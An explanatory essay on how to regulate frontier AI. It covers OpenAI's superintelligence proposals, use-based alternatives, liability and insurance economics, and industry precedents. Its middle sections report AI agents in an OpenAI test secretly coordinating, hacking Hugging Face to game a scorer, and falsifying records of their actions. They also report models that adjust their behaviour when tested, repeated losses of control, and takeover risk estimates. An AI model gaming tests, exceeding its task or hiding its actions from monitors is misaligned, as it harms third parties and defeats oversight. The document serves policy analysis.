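# Stricter rules for the most powerful AI, and whether they draw attention away from present harms

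## What OpenAI proposed in 2023 and why critics objected

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a short essay published on 22 May 2023, is about how governments and companies should oversee AI far more powerful than any that existed at the time. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote it while they were chief executive, president and chief scientist of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. They asked for strict international oversight of the most capable systems and much lighter treatment of everything below them. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have since written duties that apply only to the most powerful models. People still argue over whether such models need their own rules and whether attention to them comes at the expense of people whom ordinary AI already harms.

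Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. OpenAI defined it more loosely, as systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can). The company thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outdo experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day. It also saw a possible existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It argued that society cannot simply react to a danger of that size, and cited nuclear energy and synthetic biology as precedents.

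### The three proposals

OpenAI wanted the leading developers to coordinate and suggested two ways to do it. Major governments could set up a joint project that included many of the existing efforts, or the developers could agree to limit how fast the capability of the best systems grows each year. A company that slows down alone to test its systems falls behind those that don't, so a shared limit gives each company more reason to slow down.

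They also expected that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The AI counterpart could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and set limits on deployment and levels of security. These powers would cover only efforts above a certain threshold. The proposal left open whether the threshold would be based on a system's capability or on the resources that go into it, such as compute.

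Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is only indirect evidence of what the model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, and the data centres and power supplies behind a very large training run are hard to hide. Altman and his co-authors thought that tracking compute and energy use could make their scheme workable. Lawmakers have often used compute too, setting thresholds such as 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California.

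The agency was a distant goal for OpenAI. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of what it might one day require, and individual countries could then implement them. OpenAI wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

The remaining proposal was for research into how to make a superintelligence safe. Nobody knew how to do this, and OpenAI called it an open question that it and others were working on. The regulatory proposals depend on the answer, because without it an inspector can check security and paperwork but can hardly certify that a system is safe.

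Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also said they would not stop developing the technology, because they expected enormous benefits and thought that preventing superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. They wanted the public to set the bounds for AI systems democratically, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for that.

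### What the authors left out of scope

Much of the later dispute goes back to three short paragraphs under the heading "What's not in scope". They contain three claims that are easy to run together:

1. AI above a certain bar will have power beyond any technology yet created, and needs special treatment.
2. Companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below the bar without licences or audits, which the authors called burdensome.
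3. Applying similar standards to technology far below the bar would "water down the focus" on the systems above it.

A government could agree that superintelligence needs an international inspectorate and still require a licence for a modest program that reads X-rays, because a wrong reading can kill a patient. To justify exempting weaker systems, it would also have to judge that they are not dangerous enough to warrant the burden of regulation.

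OpenAI's essay said that the risks of existing AI seemed commensurate with those of other internet technologies, and that society's likely ways of handling them seemed appropriate. It also said that "we must mitigate the risks of today's AI technology too", so it did not deny that ordinary AI does damage. Still, the comparison reassures only readers who think society has handled the internet well. Someone who blames weak regulation for what social media did to privacy, or to teenagers, could accept the comparison and conclude that society's likely ways of handling AI are inadequate.

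The worry about watering down is a claim about regulators and politics, and OpenAI gave no evidence for it or explanation of how it would happen. Two ways seem plausible. An agency with a fixed staff that must audit every chatbot would have fewer people to audit the few systems that could do enormous damage. Lawmakers might also weaken a standard so that small firms can meet it, which would weaken it for the largest developers too. Both problems come from applying *similar* standards to weak and strong systems. They are not reasons against separate, lighter rules for weaker AI, and OpenAI did not argue against such rules.

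### Two independent objections

Debate about actual laws has mostly shifted from a hypothetical superintelligence to frontier models, which exist and which regulators can identify. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so one from 2023 may be quite ordinary by 2026. A separate tier is a set of legal duties that applies only to the most powerful models, or only to their developers.

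The main alternative is use-based regulation, in which duties depend on what people use an AI system for, whatever its power. A use-based hiring law can cover a small program that ranks job applicants and marks down women. A separate tier for the most powerful models cannot, because the program's training compute falls far below the threshold. But a separate tier can require a developer to test a huge model and guard it against theft before releasing it, when the model has no use yet and a use-based law has little to regulate.

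Some critics object to the separate tier itself. They may find it heavy-handed, since licences and audits cost money, slow down useful work and favour the companies that can afford them. Or they may think the distinction is false, because AI is a technology like any other and its dangers depend on its use, or because nobody can say where the threshold lies. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023), a newsletter essay from the same week as OpenAI's, argued that OpenAI had explained superintelligence by reference to AGI, which has no settled definition, so superintelligence had none either. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it matters less for the inspection scheme, because a compute threshold can operate without any definition of superintelligence. Without one, however, it is hard to tell whether the threshold is in the right place.

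The distraction argument is a different complaint, that attention to existential risk or superintelligence reduces action on present harms. These are harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud, deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video), loss of privacy and damage to users' mental health. The argument is true only if lawmakers, journalists or funders do less about these harms than they would have done if nobody had raised the larger fear.

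The Algorithmic Bridge also came close to this argument. The newsletter's author noted that existing regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, could help govern AI, and that efforts already under way dealt with current problems. The author also suggested that the possibility of superintelligence might be the only reason to want a new agency, and that OpenAI could influence that agency. These are reasons to doubt that a new agency is needed. To show that it would draw attention away from present harms, one would also have to show that existing regulators would do less once it existed.

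OpenAI and its critics both assume that attention is scarce and that rules for weak and strong AI systems compete for it. Altman and his co-authors feared that rules for weak systems would take attention away from the strong ones, while the critics fear that rules for strong systems will take it away from present harms.

A person can accept the objection to a separate tier of rules and reject the distraction argument, or the other way round, because whether a rule is justified is a separate question from how it affects other rules. *Welcome to the Machine*, by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, criticises an industrial policy plan that OpenAI published in 2026, arguing that centralised coordination tends to favour a handful of dominant firms. Someone can hold that view without wanting any new rules on biased or deceptive AI. A civil-rights lawyer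 might think a separate tier is sensible and still fear that it will be the only AI bill a legislature passes that year.

Another criticism concerns OpenAI's conduct. A writer for Tech Policy Press, an online publication about technology policy, faulted the company for lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that called for audits of frontier models, incident reports and safety protocols. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The writer also faulted OpenAI for trying to weaken oversight of high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act, which classifies systems as high-risk largely by how they are used. The writer evidently thought both kinds of rule were worth having.

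### OpenAI's position since then

OpenAI has continued to distinguish the most powerful systems from the rest. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) held that AI at about its 2025 level should spread everywhere, with minimal additional regulation for most developers and open-source models, and without a patchwork of fifty state laws. If superintelligence came at unprecedented speed, OpenAI thought typical regulation probably could not do much, and it would expect to work closely with the executive branches of several governments, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

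OpenAI's position on how much mandatory regulation the most powerful AI needs shifted within a few months. In early June 2026, Altman urged Congress to reject government approval of models before release and instead fund testing by the Commerce Department, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. Days later, in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, repeated the call for an international organisation, partly to make it possible to slow frontier development when needed. Then OpenAI's own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a state AI safety law it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

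By September, OpenAI wanted mandatory national rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation "gates" before deployment. How much these gates differ from the approvals Altman had resisted in June depends on who decides whether a model passes. OpenAI still wanted the frontier requirements to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, not to startups, small developers or researchers far from the frontier. The agenda that OpenAI (2026) set out in June covers youth safety and deepfakes as well as frontier safety.

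In OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". A developer would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before moving past each capability threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

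They backed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick. Pachocki (2026) had proposed this a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. If p is the probability a model gives to the piece of text that actually comes next, the cross-entropy loss, L, is the average of −ln p over all the pieces in the text, and perplexity is e^L. A model that is always certain and always right has a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is typically as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, to under 0.8 for its newest models. Perplexity cannot go below 1, so these must be figures on the logarithmic scale of the loss, which Pachocki treats as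 equivalent.

A perplexity limit is based on one result of training rather than on the compute that goes into it. If a developer finds a more efficient training method, the same compute yields a better predictor, and a perplexity limit would reflect that improvement while a compute threshold would not.

The 2026 proposal is weaker on enforcement than the 2023 essay. As Constantin pointed out, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in a brief commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, since a duty to demonstrate safeguards would be a real limit if someone enforced it. Pachocki suggested that laboratories check one another's safety claims,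 which would be much weaker oversight than an international authority with powers of inspection.

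## Why the most capable AI might need stricter rules of its own

OpenAI's 2023 essay asserted that superintelligence needs special treatment, but did little to argue for it. Other writers have since supplied arguments, and most of these apply to frontier models too, which could be dangerous well before they are superintelligent. Put together, the case for a separate tier looks something like this:

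1. The most capable AI could cause extreme harm, and some of that harm may be irreversible.
2. Dangerous abilities can appear before anyone has measured them.
3. Courts and the regulators of particular sectors act after the harm.
4. Few firms build such systems, so strict duties cost society little.

If all this is true, governments have good reason to impose duties on those firms before anything goes wrong. The argument also assumes the duties would work, which is far from obvious while nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe.

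### How bad the harm could be

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, warned that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and possibly irreversible harms, though it added that experts disagree about how likely these are. Societies usually make a new technology safe by waiting for accidents and then fixing what caused them. That method fails if an accident cannot be undone or leaves nobody to learn from it.

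The most drastic possibility is an AI takeover. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026 and gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover: AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano told his audience that the risk of this within three years is high (*'Sock puppets'*, Field, 2026). At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to ensure it stays under control.

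A week later, Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, put the risk of a takeover within the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Semafor, 2026), so he is not just repeating an old fear. The two men's warnings support the premise that the harm could be extreme, but they are judgements, and there is no record of past takeovers from which to calculate 10%. People who regard AI as a normal technology think such figures are far too high.

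The philosopher Huw Price thinks a government can decide whether to take the risk seriously without settling how likely it is. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) replies to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. His principle is that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

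The argument is that the burden of proof should depend on which mistake would be worse. An emergency room treats many patients as possible heart attack cases because sending a real one home is much worse than running an unnecessary test. A criminal court demands strong evidence of guilt because convicting an innocent person is considered worse than acquitting a guilty one. For AI, the worse mistake is to dismiss an existential risk that turns out to be real, so the burden should fall mainly on those who want to dismiss it. Price thought that regulators need to deal with both existential risk and present harms, and he called the polarisation between the two camps an unnecessary distraction.

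Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after managers overruled engineers who had warned that seals might fail in cold weather. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that threatens humanity, Price suggested using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk.

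Even that bound is generous if only expected deaths count. NASA's target implied 7 × 1/100,000, or 0.00007, expected deaths per launch. With eight billion lives at stake, keeping expected deaths that low would require an extinction probability of about one in 100 trillion. Nobody could show that any powerful new technology is that safe, so the principle needs a limit.

If tiny probabilities matter, someone can block anything by describing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price accepted this as a reasonable point but replied that the probabilities claimed for AI are very far from tiny. He was also not persuaded by the objection that these probabilities are not objective. Risk managers often have to use rough expert estimates, and the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either.

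This is a convincing argument for assessing the risk. It does not establish how far a government should restrict AI in the meantime, because restrictions can also do harm, for instance by delaying a medical discovery. Price's reasoning easily justifies required tests and incident reports, but a licence that could keep a useful model off the market for a year needs more evidence than he offers.

### Abilities that appear before anyone has measured them

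Developers train a very large network and then find out what it can do, rather than programming its abilities one at a time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that people often learn of an ability only after training, or even after release, and that this is why governments use training compute as an early proxy for danger.

Waiting until release may also be too late because someone could steal the model first. Belfield says that no AI company in 2024 met the security level that would probably keep out cybercrime syndicates or malicious insiders. According to Constantin, Christiano said in November 2026 that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading AI developer. Christiano wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security,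 but admitted that few people agreed.

The Hugging Face break-in is the best evidence so far that AI systems can surprise their own developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. In a report for the evaluation organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

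The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how an automated program scored the test so that they could cheat. Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had received impossible tasks by accident. They joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned work. Some also looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

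OpenAI was measuring how well agents could hack when it discovered that hundreds of them could organise a joint campaign and reach milestones that none could have reached alone. The campaign began in the company's own test, and the agents ran on several models, including an internal one. A rule that applied only when a company releases a model would not have covered it.

The incident is much weaker evidence of extreme harm. The agents committed a serious break-in to get a passing score, but that is a long way from a takeover. The investigation also had limits. Three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. The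 investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Compulsory tests would not fully solve the problem of unmeasured abilities. Christiano warned that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the tester wants, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. If so, a model could hide a dangerous ability even from a tester who looks for it, and pass a test it ought to fail. This strengthens the case for worrying about the most capable models, but weakens the case for testing as one of the main remedies. Sensible strict rules would therefore also require good security and close monitoring, which still help when a test has missed something.

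### Why liability fails for very large harms

Courts can make a company pay for the damage it causes, as California hopes they will in its lawsuit against OpenAI over the break-in, and the prospect of paying should make companies careful. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained why this can fail when someone is what lawyers call "judgment proof", meaning unable to pay the full damages. In an example from his *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a person with $30,000 treats an accident that would bring $100,000 of liability exactly like one that would bring $30,000, because they lose everything either way.

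Take an AI firm worth $20 billion that has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage:

- The expected harm is 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year.
- The expected liability is at most 0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million a year.

The firm's incentive to take care is 50 times too weak because the damage is 50 times what the firm can pay. This ratio is the same however likely the damage is.

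Suppose a safety programme would cost $100 million a year and halve the risk, saving society an expected $500 million a year. The programme would be well worth having. But it would cut the firm's expected liability by just $10 million, so a firm that cared only about money would not pay for it.

Shavell put this more generally. Let *x* be spending on care and *p*(*x*) the yearly probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. If the damage is *H*, society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*H* is as small as possible. A firm with assets *A*, smaller than *H*, will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*A* if it is neutral about risk and must pay for any accident it causes. In the example, the firm stops spending when another dollar lowers the probability by one in 20 billion, while society would want it to continue until another dollar lowers the probability by only one in a trillion.

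The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing. Suppose a cheaper programme costs $15 million, halves the risk and counts as proper care. If the firm had to pay for every accident regardless of fault, the programme would reduce its expected liability by only $10 million, so it would not buy it. Under negligence, the programme would remove the whole $20 million, so the firm would buy it. It would still refuse the $100 million programme. A negligence rule also requires courts to know what proper care is, and there is no agreed standard for frontier AI.

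#### Can real AI companies pay?

Whether an AI developer could survive liability for a disaster depends on the company and the size of the disaster. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many of the start-ups probably could not, although his figures are from 2025 and the leading start-ups have grown since. A $1 trillion loss would exceed the net assets of any of the four large companies.

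Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expected the main problem to be companies' inability to pay for accidents, and was surprised to conclude that it wasn't. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks competition is a bigger distortion. Companies will make chatbots more reliable anyway because that wins customers, but research on rare catastrophes attracts few customers and is easy to postpone when companies are competing to move fast.

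His evidence is suggestive but not decisive. It includes press reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to get more priority. But if he is right, liability would be too weak even for companies that can pay, and a duty that binds all competitors at once becomes more attractive.

#### Insurance and punitive damages

In the example, a fair premium to insure the firm fully would be $1 billion a year, and $980 million of that would pay for losses the firm would never bear. Shavell showed that a risk-neutral firm in this position will buy no insurance, so a government would have to make it compulsory.

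The size of the insurance market also limits what compulsory cover can do. If the firm added a $20 billion policy to its own $20 billion, it and its insurer would have $40 billion at stake, and their combined incentive would still be 25 times too weak. The surplus of all American property and casualty insurers is about $1.1 trillion, according to Trout, so one disaster of this size would use up nearly all of it. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harms and failures of critical infrastructure, which are some of the likelier forms of AI catastrophe.

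Insurance can also make things worse if the insurer cannot tell how careful its customer is. Shavell's example was a utility that trains its nuclear operators badly because it is insured and the insurer can't see the training. Trout would require a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes with one specialised insurer, ideally one they owned together, which would have the resources to study them closely. This may well be a good idea, but it would itself be a kind of separate tier for those developers.

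Another reply is to make firms pay extra for smaller accidents that they can afford. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed punitive damages for harms correlated with uninsurable disasters. Suppose the firm also has a 10% chance each year of a $10 million accident that shows the same kind of danger. Because the threat of liability for the catastrophe is $980 million a year too small, a court would have to add $9.8 billion, or 980 times the harm, to the damages for the small accident to make up the difference.

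The amount is startling, but the firm could at least pay it. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that using punitive damages this way would be unprecedented, might violate the constitutional right to due process, and would give companies only a noisy signal about what to fix. A simpler problem is that a catastrophe may not be preceded by a small accident. Trout prefers to have the government act as insurer of last resort and charge premiums according to risk, though no government could compensate anyone for human extinction. Someone would also have to assess each developer's risk, and it is hard to see how they could do that without the tests and access that a separate tier would require.

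#### What regulators can add

Some sector regulators, such as those for aircraft and medicines, approve products before anyone uses them. But a newly trained general-purpose model may not belong to any sector yet, and until it does, it is roughly right to say that sector regulators act only after harm occurs.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Nobody could pay for a trillion-dollar harm, which is a strong reason for regulation. But developers know far more about their models than any official does, which favours liability. Shavell had earlier concluded, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), that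 neither reduces risk properly alone, since regulators know too little and injurers can escape some of the cost. Rules that force developers to share test results seem especially useful here because they give regulators information they lack.

### Few firms, but possibly many people who pay

Belfield estimated that regulation of frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Each would train a frontier model only once or twice a year, and complying would cost a small fraction of its development spending. The argument is quite persuasive about the costs of paperwork and testing.

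His estimate assumes that progress will continue to need enormous amounts of compute. He acknowledged that better algorithms, or training spread across many locations, could make his proposals much less compelling. If a small company can cheaply train a dangerous model, the rules will either miss it or have to cover many more firms, and lawmakers will have to decide where to set the threshold.

The number of firms is also a poor guide to the cost to society, because a few firms can serve a very large number of people. Suppose that a hundred million users would each gain $10 a month from a better model. A review that delayed it by three months would cost them $3 billion, three times the expected yearly harm in the liability example. Testing that the developer can do while it prepares the release would cost users almost nothing. Strict duties on a few firms are therefore cheap only if they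 cause little delay. But if Christiano's estimate of the risk is anywhere near right, a real reduction in that risk would be well worth a three-month delay.

### How wider rules could water down the strict ones

OpenAI's worry that similar standards for weaker technology would "water down the focus" is most plausible where experts are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists increasing the number of auditors quickly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges for outside inspection. METR's inquiry into one incident, the Hugging Face attack, required three specialists, repeated visits to OpenAI and roughly $400,000 worth of AI usage.

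An agency with 20 such specialists could assign two of them full-time to each of ten developers. If the law were extended to 400 developers and the agency got no more staff, each developer would get about two and a half weeks of one person's time a year. That is enough time to check a form, but hardly enough to find out whether a company's safety claims are true.

Politics could do similar damage before the agency opens. A bill that imposes audits on every start-up and university laboratory has opponents in many more legislators' districts than one that covers only ten giant companies, and those opponents attract much more sympathy than rich companies do. The easiest way to win them over is to weaken the standard for everyone, including the largest companies.

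Limiting who must report incidents can also help officials find the serious ones. Suppose officials can read 500 incident reports a year, and ten of the reports they receive describe something alarming at a frontier developer. If only frontier developers must report, and they send 200 reports, the officials will read all ten. If every company with an AI product must report, and 50,000 reports arrive in no particular order, the officials will read 1% of them and most likely miss all ten.

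All of this is plausible, but it depends on everyone sharing the same specialists, standard and pile of reports. A government employment agency could enforce a law that makes employers tell job applicants when software has ranked them, without needing experts on frontier models. Officials can sort incident reports by developer before reading them. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that existing authorities could deal with some of the risks that such reports reveal, which would reduce a frontier agency's workload. Legislators can charge fees to pay for extra inspectors.

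Wider rules might even ease the shortage of auditors. If more companies had to hire auditors for simple checks, more people would enter the profession, and some would become good enough for the hardest cases. Brundage and colleagues proposed a basic audit for all frontier developers and a more demanding one for those closest to the state of the art. A regulator could add still lighter checks for weaker AI.

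### Aviation, nuclear power and medicines

Brundage and colleagues say that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. Supporters of stricter rules often look to aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where companies have to show that something is safe before the public is exposed to it. Each of these fields resembles AI in different ways, but none is a very good match.

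Aviation regulators approve the design of an aircraft before it carries passengers. They can be confident that accidents are rare because about 100,000 commercial flights take place each day, mostly on aircraft with long records, and because investigators study the crashes. Frontier models have no comparable record, since there are few of them and each generation differs from the last. A fault in a popular model is also present everywhere people use it, whereas a crash destroys one aircraft.

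A nuclear plant operator has to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is acceptably safe. Belfield suggested that AI developers might do the same before a frontier training run. Nuclear engineers can write a safety case because they understand reactors well enough to list the main ways one could fail, but nobody understands large neural networks that well. AI models also carry a risk that power stations don't, because a model is a set of files that a thief could copy.

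AI may be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect. Belfield counted only one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain. By comparison, the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, which countries use to restrict exports of nuclear technology, have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, used nuclear power as a precedent to argue that frontier developers alone should be liable for certain AI catastrophes, regardless of fault, up to a limit and with compulsory insurance. The limit makes the risk insurable, but the developer pays nothing for damage above it, so a country that adopted this scheme would still want inspectors.

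The closest precedent for testing AI before release is the clinical trials a company must run before it can sell a new medicine. But a trial covers a particular disease, dose and group of patients, while a general-purpose model has no such list of uses, and its users will find new ones after testing ends. Unlike a medicine, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better.

Regulators in these industries also set rules for less dangerous products, such as light aircraft, small research reactors and medicines sold without a prescription. These rules are usually less demanding than those for airliners, nuclear power stations and powerful new drugs. The precedents therefore support requiring proof of safety before use, but they give little support to OpenAI's wish to exempt everything below a high threshold from licences and audits. They also suggest that one agency can supervise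 both airliners and light aircraft without obviously losing its focus on airliners, although aviation agencies have had decades to train inspectors and a new AI agency would start with very few.

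## Why critics would regulate AI like other technology

Many people who oppose a separate tier still want governments to regulate AI, roughly as they regulate electricity, cars and software. The rules would apply mainly where people use the technology and respond mainly to harms that have already appeared. The fullest case for this is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that people can and should stay in control of AI without drastic new policies. The word doesn't imply that AI is minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

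### Capability and real-world power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four steps that people often lump together as AI progress. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it, people start using them, and eventually firms, habits and laws change to suit them. Different limits apply to the speed of each step, so models can improve enormously in a year while little changes outside the lab.

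Critics cite electricity as a historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for productivity. Factory owners benefited only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant training and organising workers differently.

AI adoption looked similar in 2024. In August, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies AI made those hours about 25% more productive. Narayanan and Kapoor added in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day.

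Critics also distrust benchmarks, because the parts of a profession that are easy to grade tend to be the less important ones. GPT-4, a 2023 model, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, and hardly tests the judgement needed for a court filing.

Critics argue that if AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, then employers, hospitals, courts and legislatures have many chances to intervene between a new capability and its effects. On this view, faster progress in the laboratory is less alarming. So is AI that improves itself, because many of the limits on its power, such as the time a drug trial takes, lie outside it.

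### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Most of the essay's predictions span decades, so nobody can judge them yet. The early evidence on jobs supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, accepted in 2026 that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation.

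The evidence from software is mixed. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real-world software engineering seemed modest, which is out of date at the leading laboratories. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The essay would lead one to expect this gap between capability and results. The following month, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and which is closer to the truth matters because Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI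 achieves self-improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most testable prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest that no AI had won before. But Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that a team of ten professional forecasters scored only 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. The prediction has held so far, but the gap has shrunk from 20 points in spring 2025. The bots had almost caught up by spring 2026 and were still about level that summer. These results are consistent both with the two teams being close to the limit of what anyone can predict, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, and with the bots being about to pull ahead.

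The claim that risks arise at deployment has fared worst. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test inside OpenAI. OpenAI also admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor had written a year earlier that people could control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so did not seem particularly hard.

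They could reply that OpenAI's failures were ordinary, such as a leaky test environment and poor monitoring, and can be fixed without a scientific breakthrough. They may well be right. California's lawyers blame the company's decisions and dismiss talk of rogue AI as science fiction. But if control is easy and a leading developer still fails at it 80 times, the case for a legal duty is stronger.

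The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* criticizes the essay more broadly. The group's members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They deny that advanced AI would spread slowly or that control alone would be enough, and they object to setting some risks aside as speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor think the two worldviews are so different that anyone who mixes them risks contradicting themselves. Legislators can still support a policy that makes sense under both. In 2025, the two groups were working on a joint statement of where they agree.

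### Rules that follow the use

If danger comes mainly from deployment, duties should fall on whoever deploys the system. A language model can do little damage drafting birthday messages, but if a hospital lets the same model decide which patients see a doctor first, a mistake could kill someone. A rule tied to the model would therefore be too strict for the birthday messages or too lax for the hospital. The hospital also knows things the developer doesn't, such as how ill its patients are and whether a nurse checks the model's decisions.

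A model-based rule would not cover, for example, a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a hospital software company, found the tool accurate in its own validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor found that most systems for predicting how individuals will behave, including those that estimate criminal risk, use simple statistical methods that are decades old. These systems affect who gets bail or insurance, but no plausible compute threshold would cover them.

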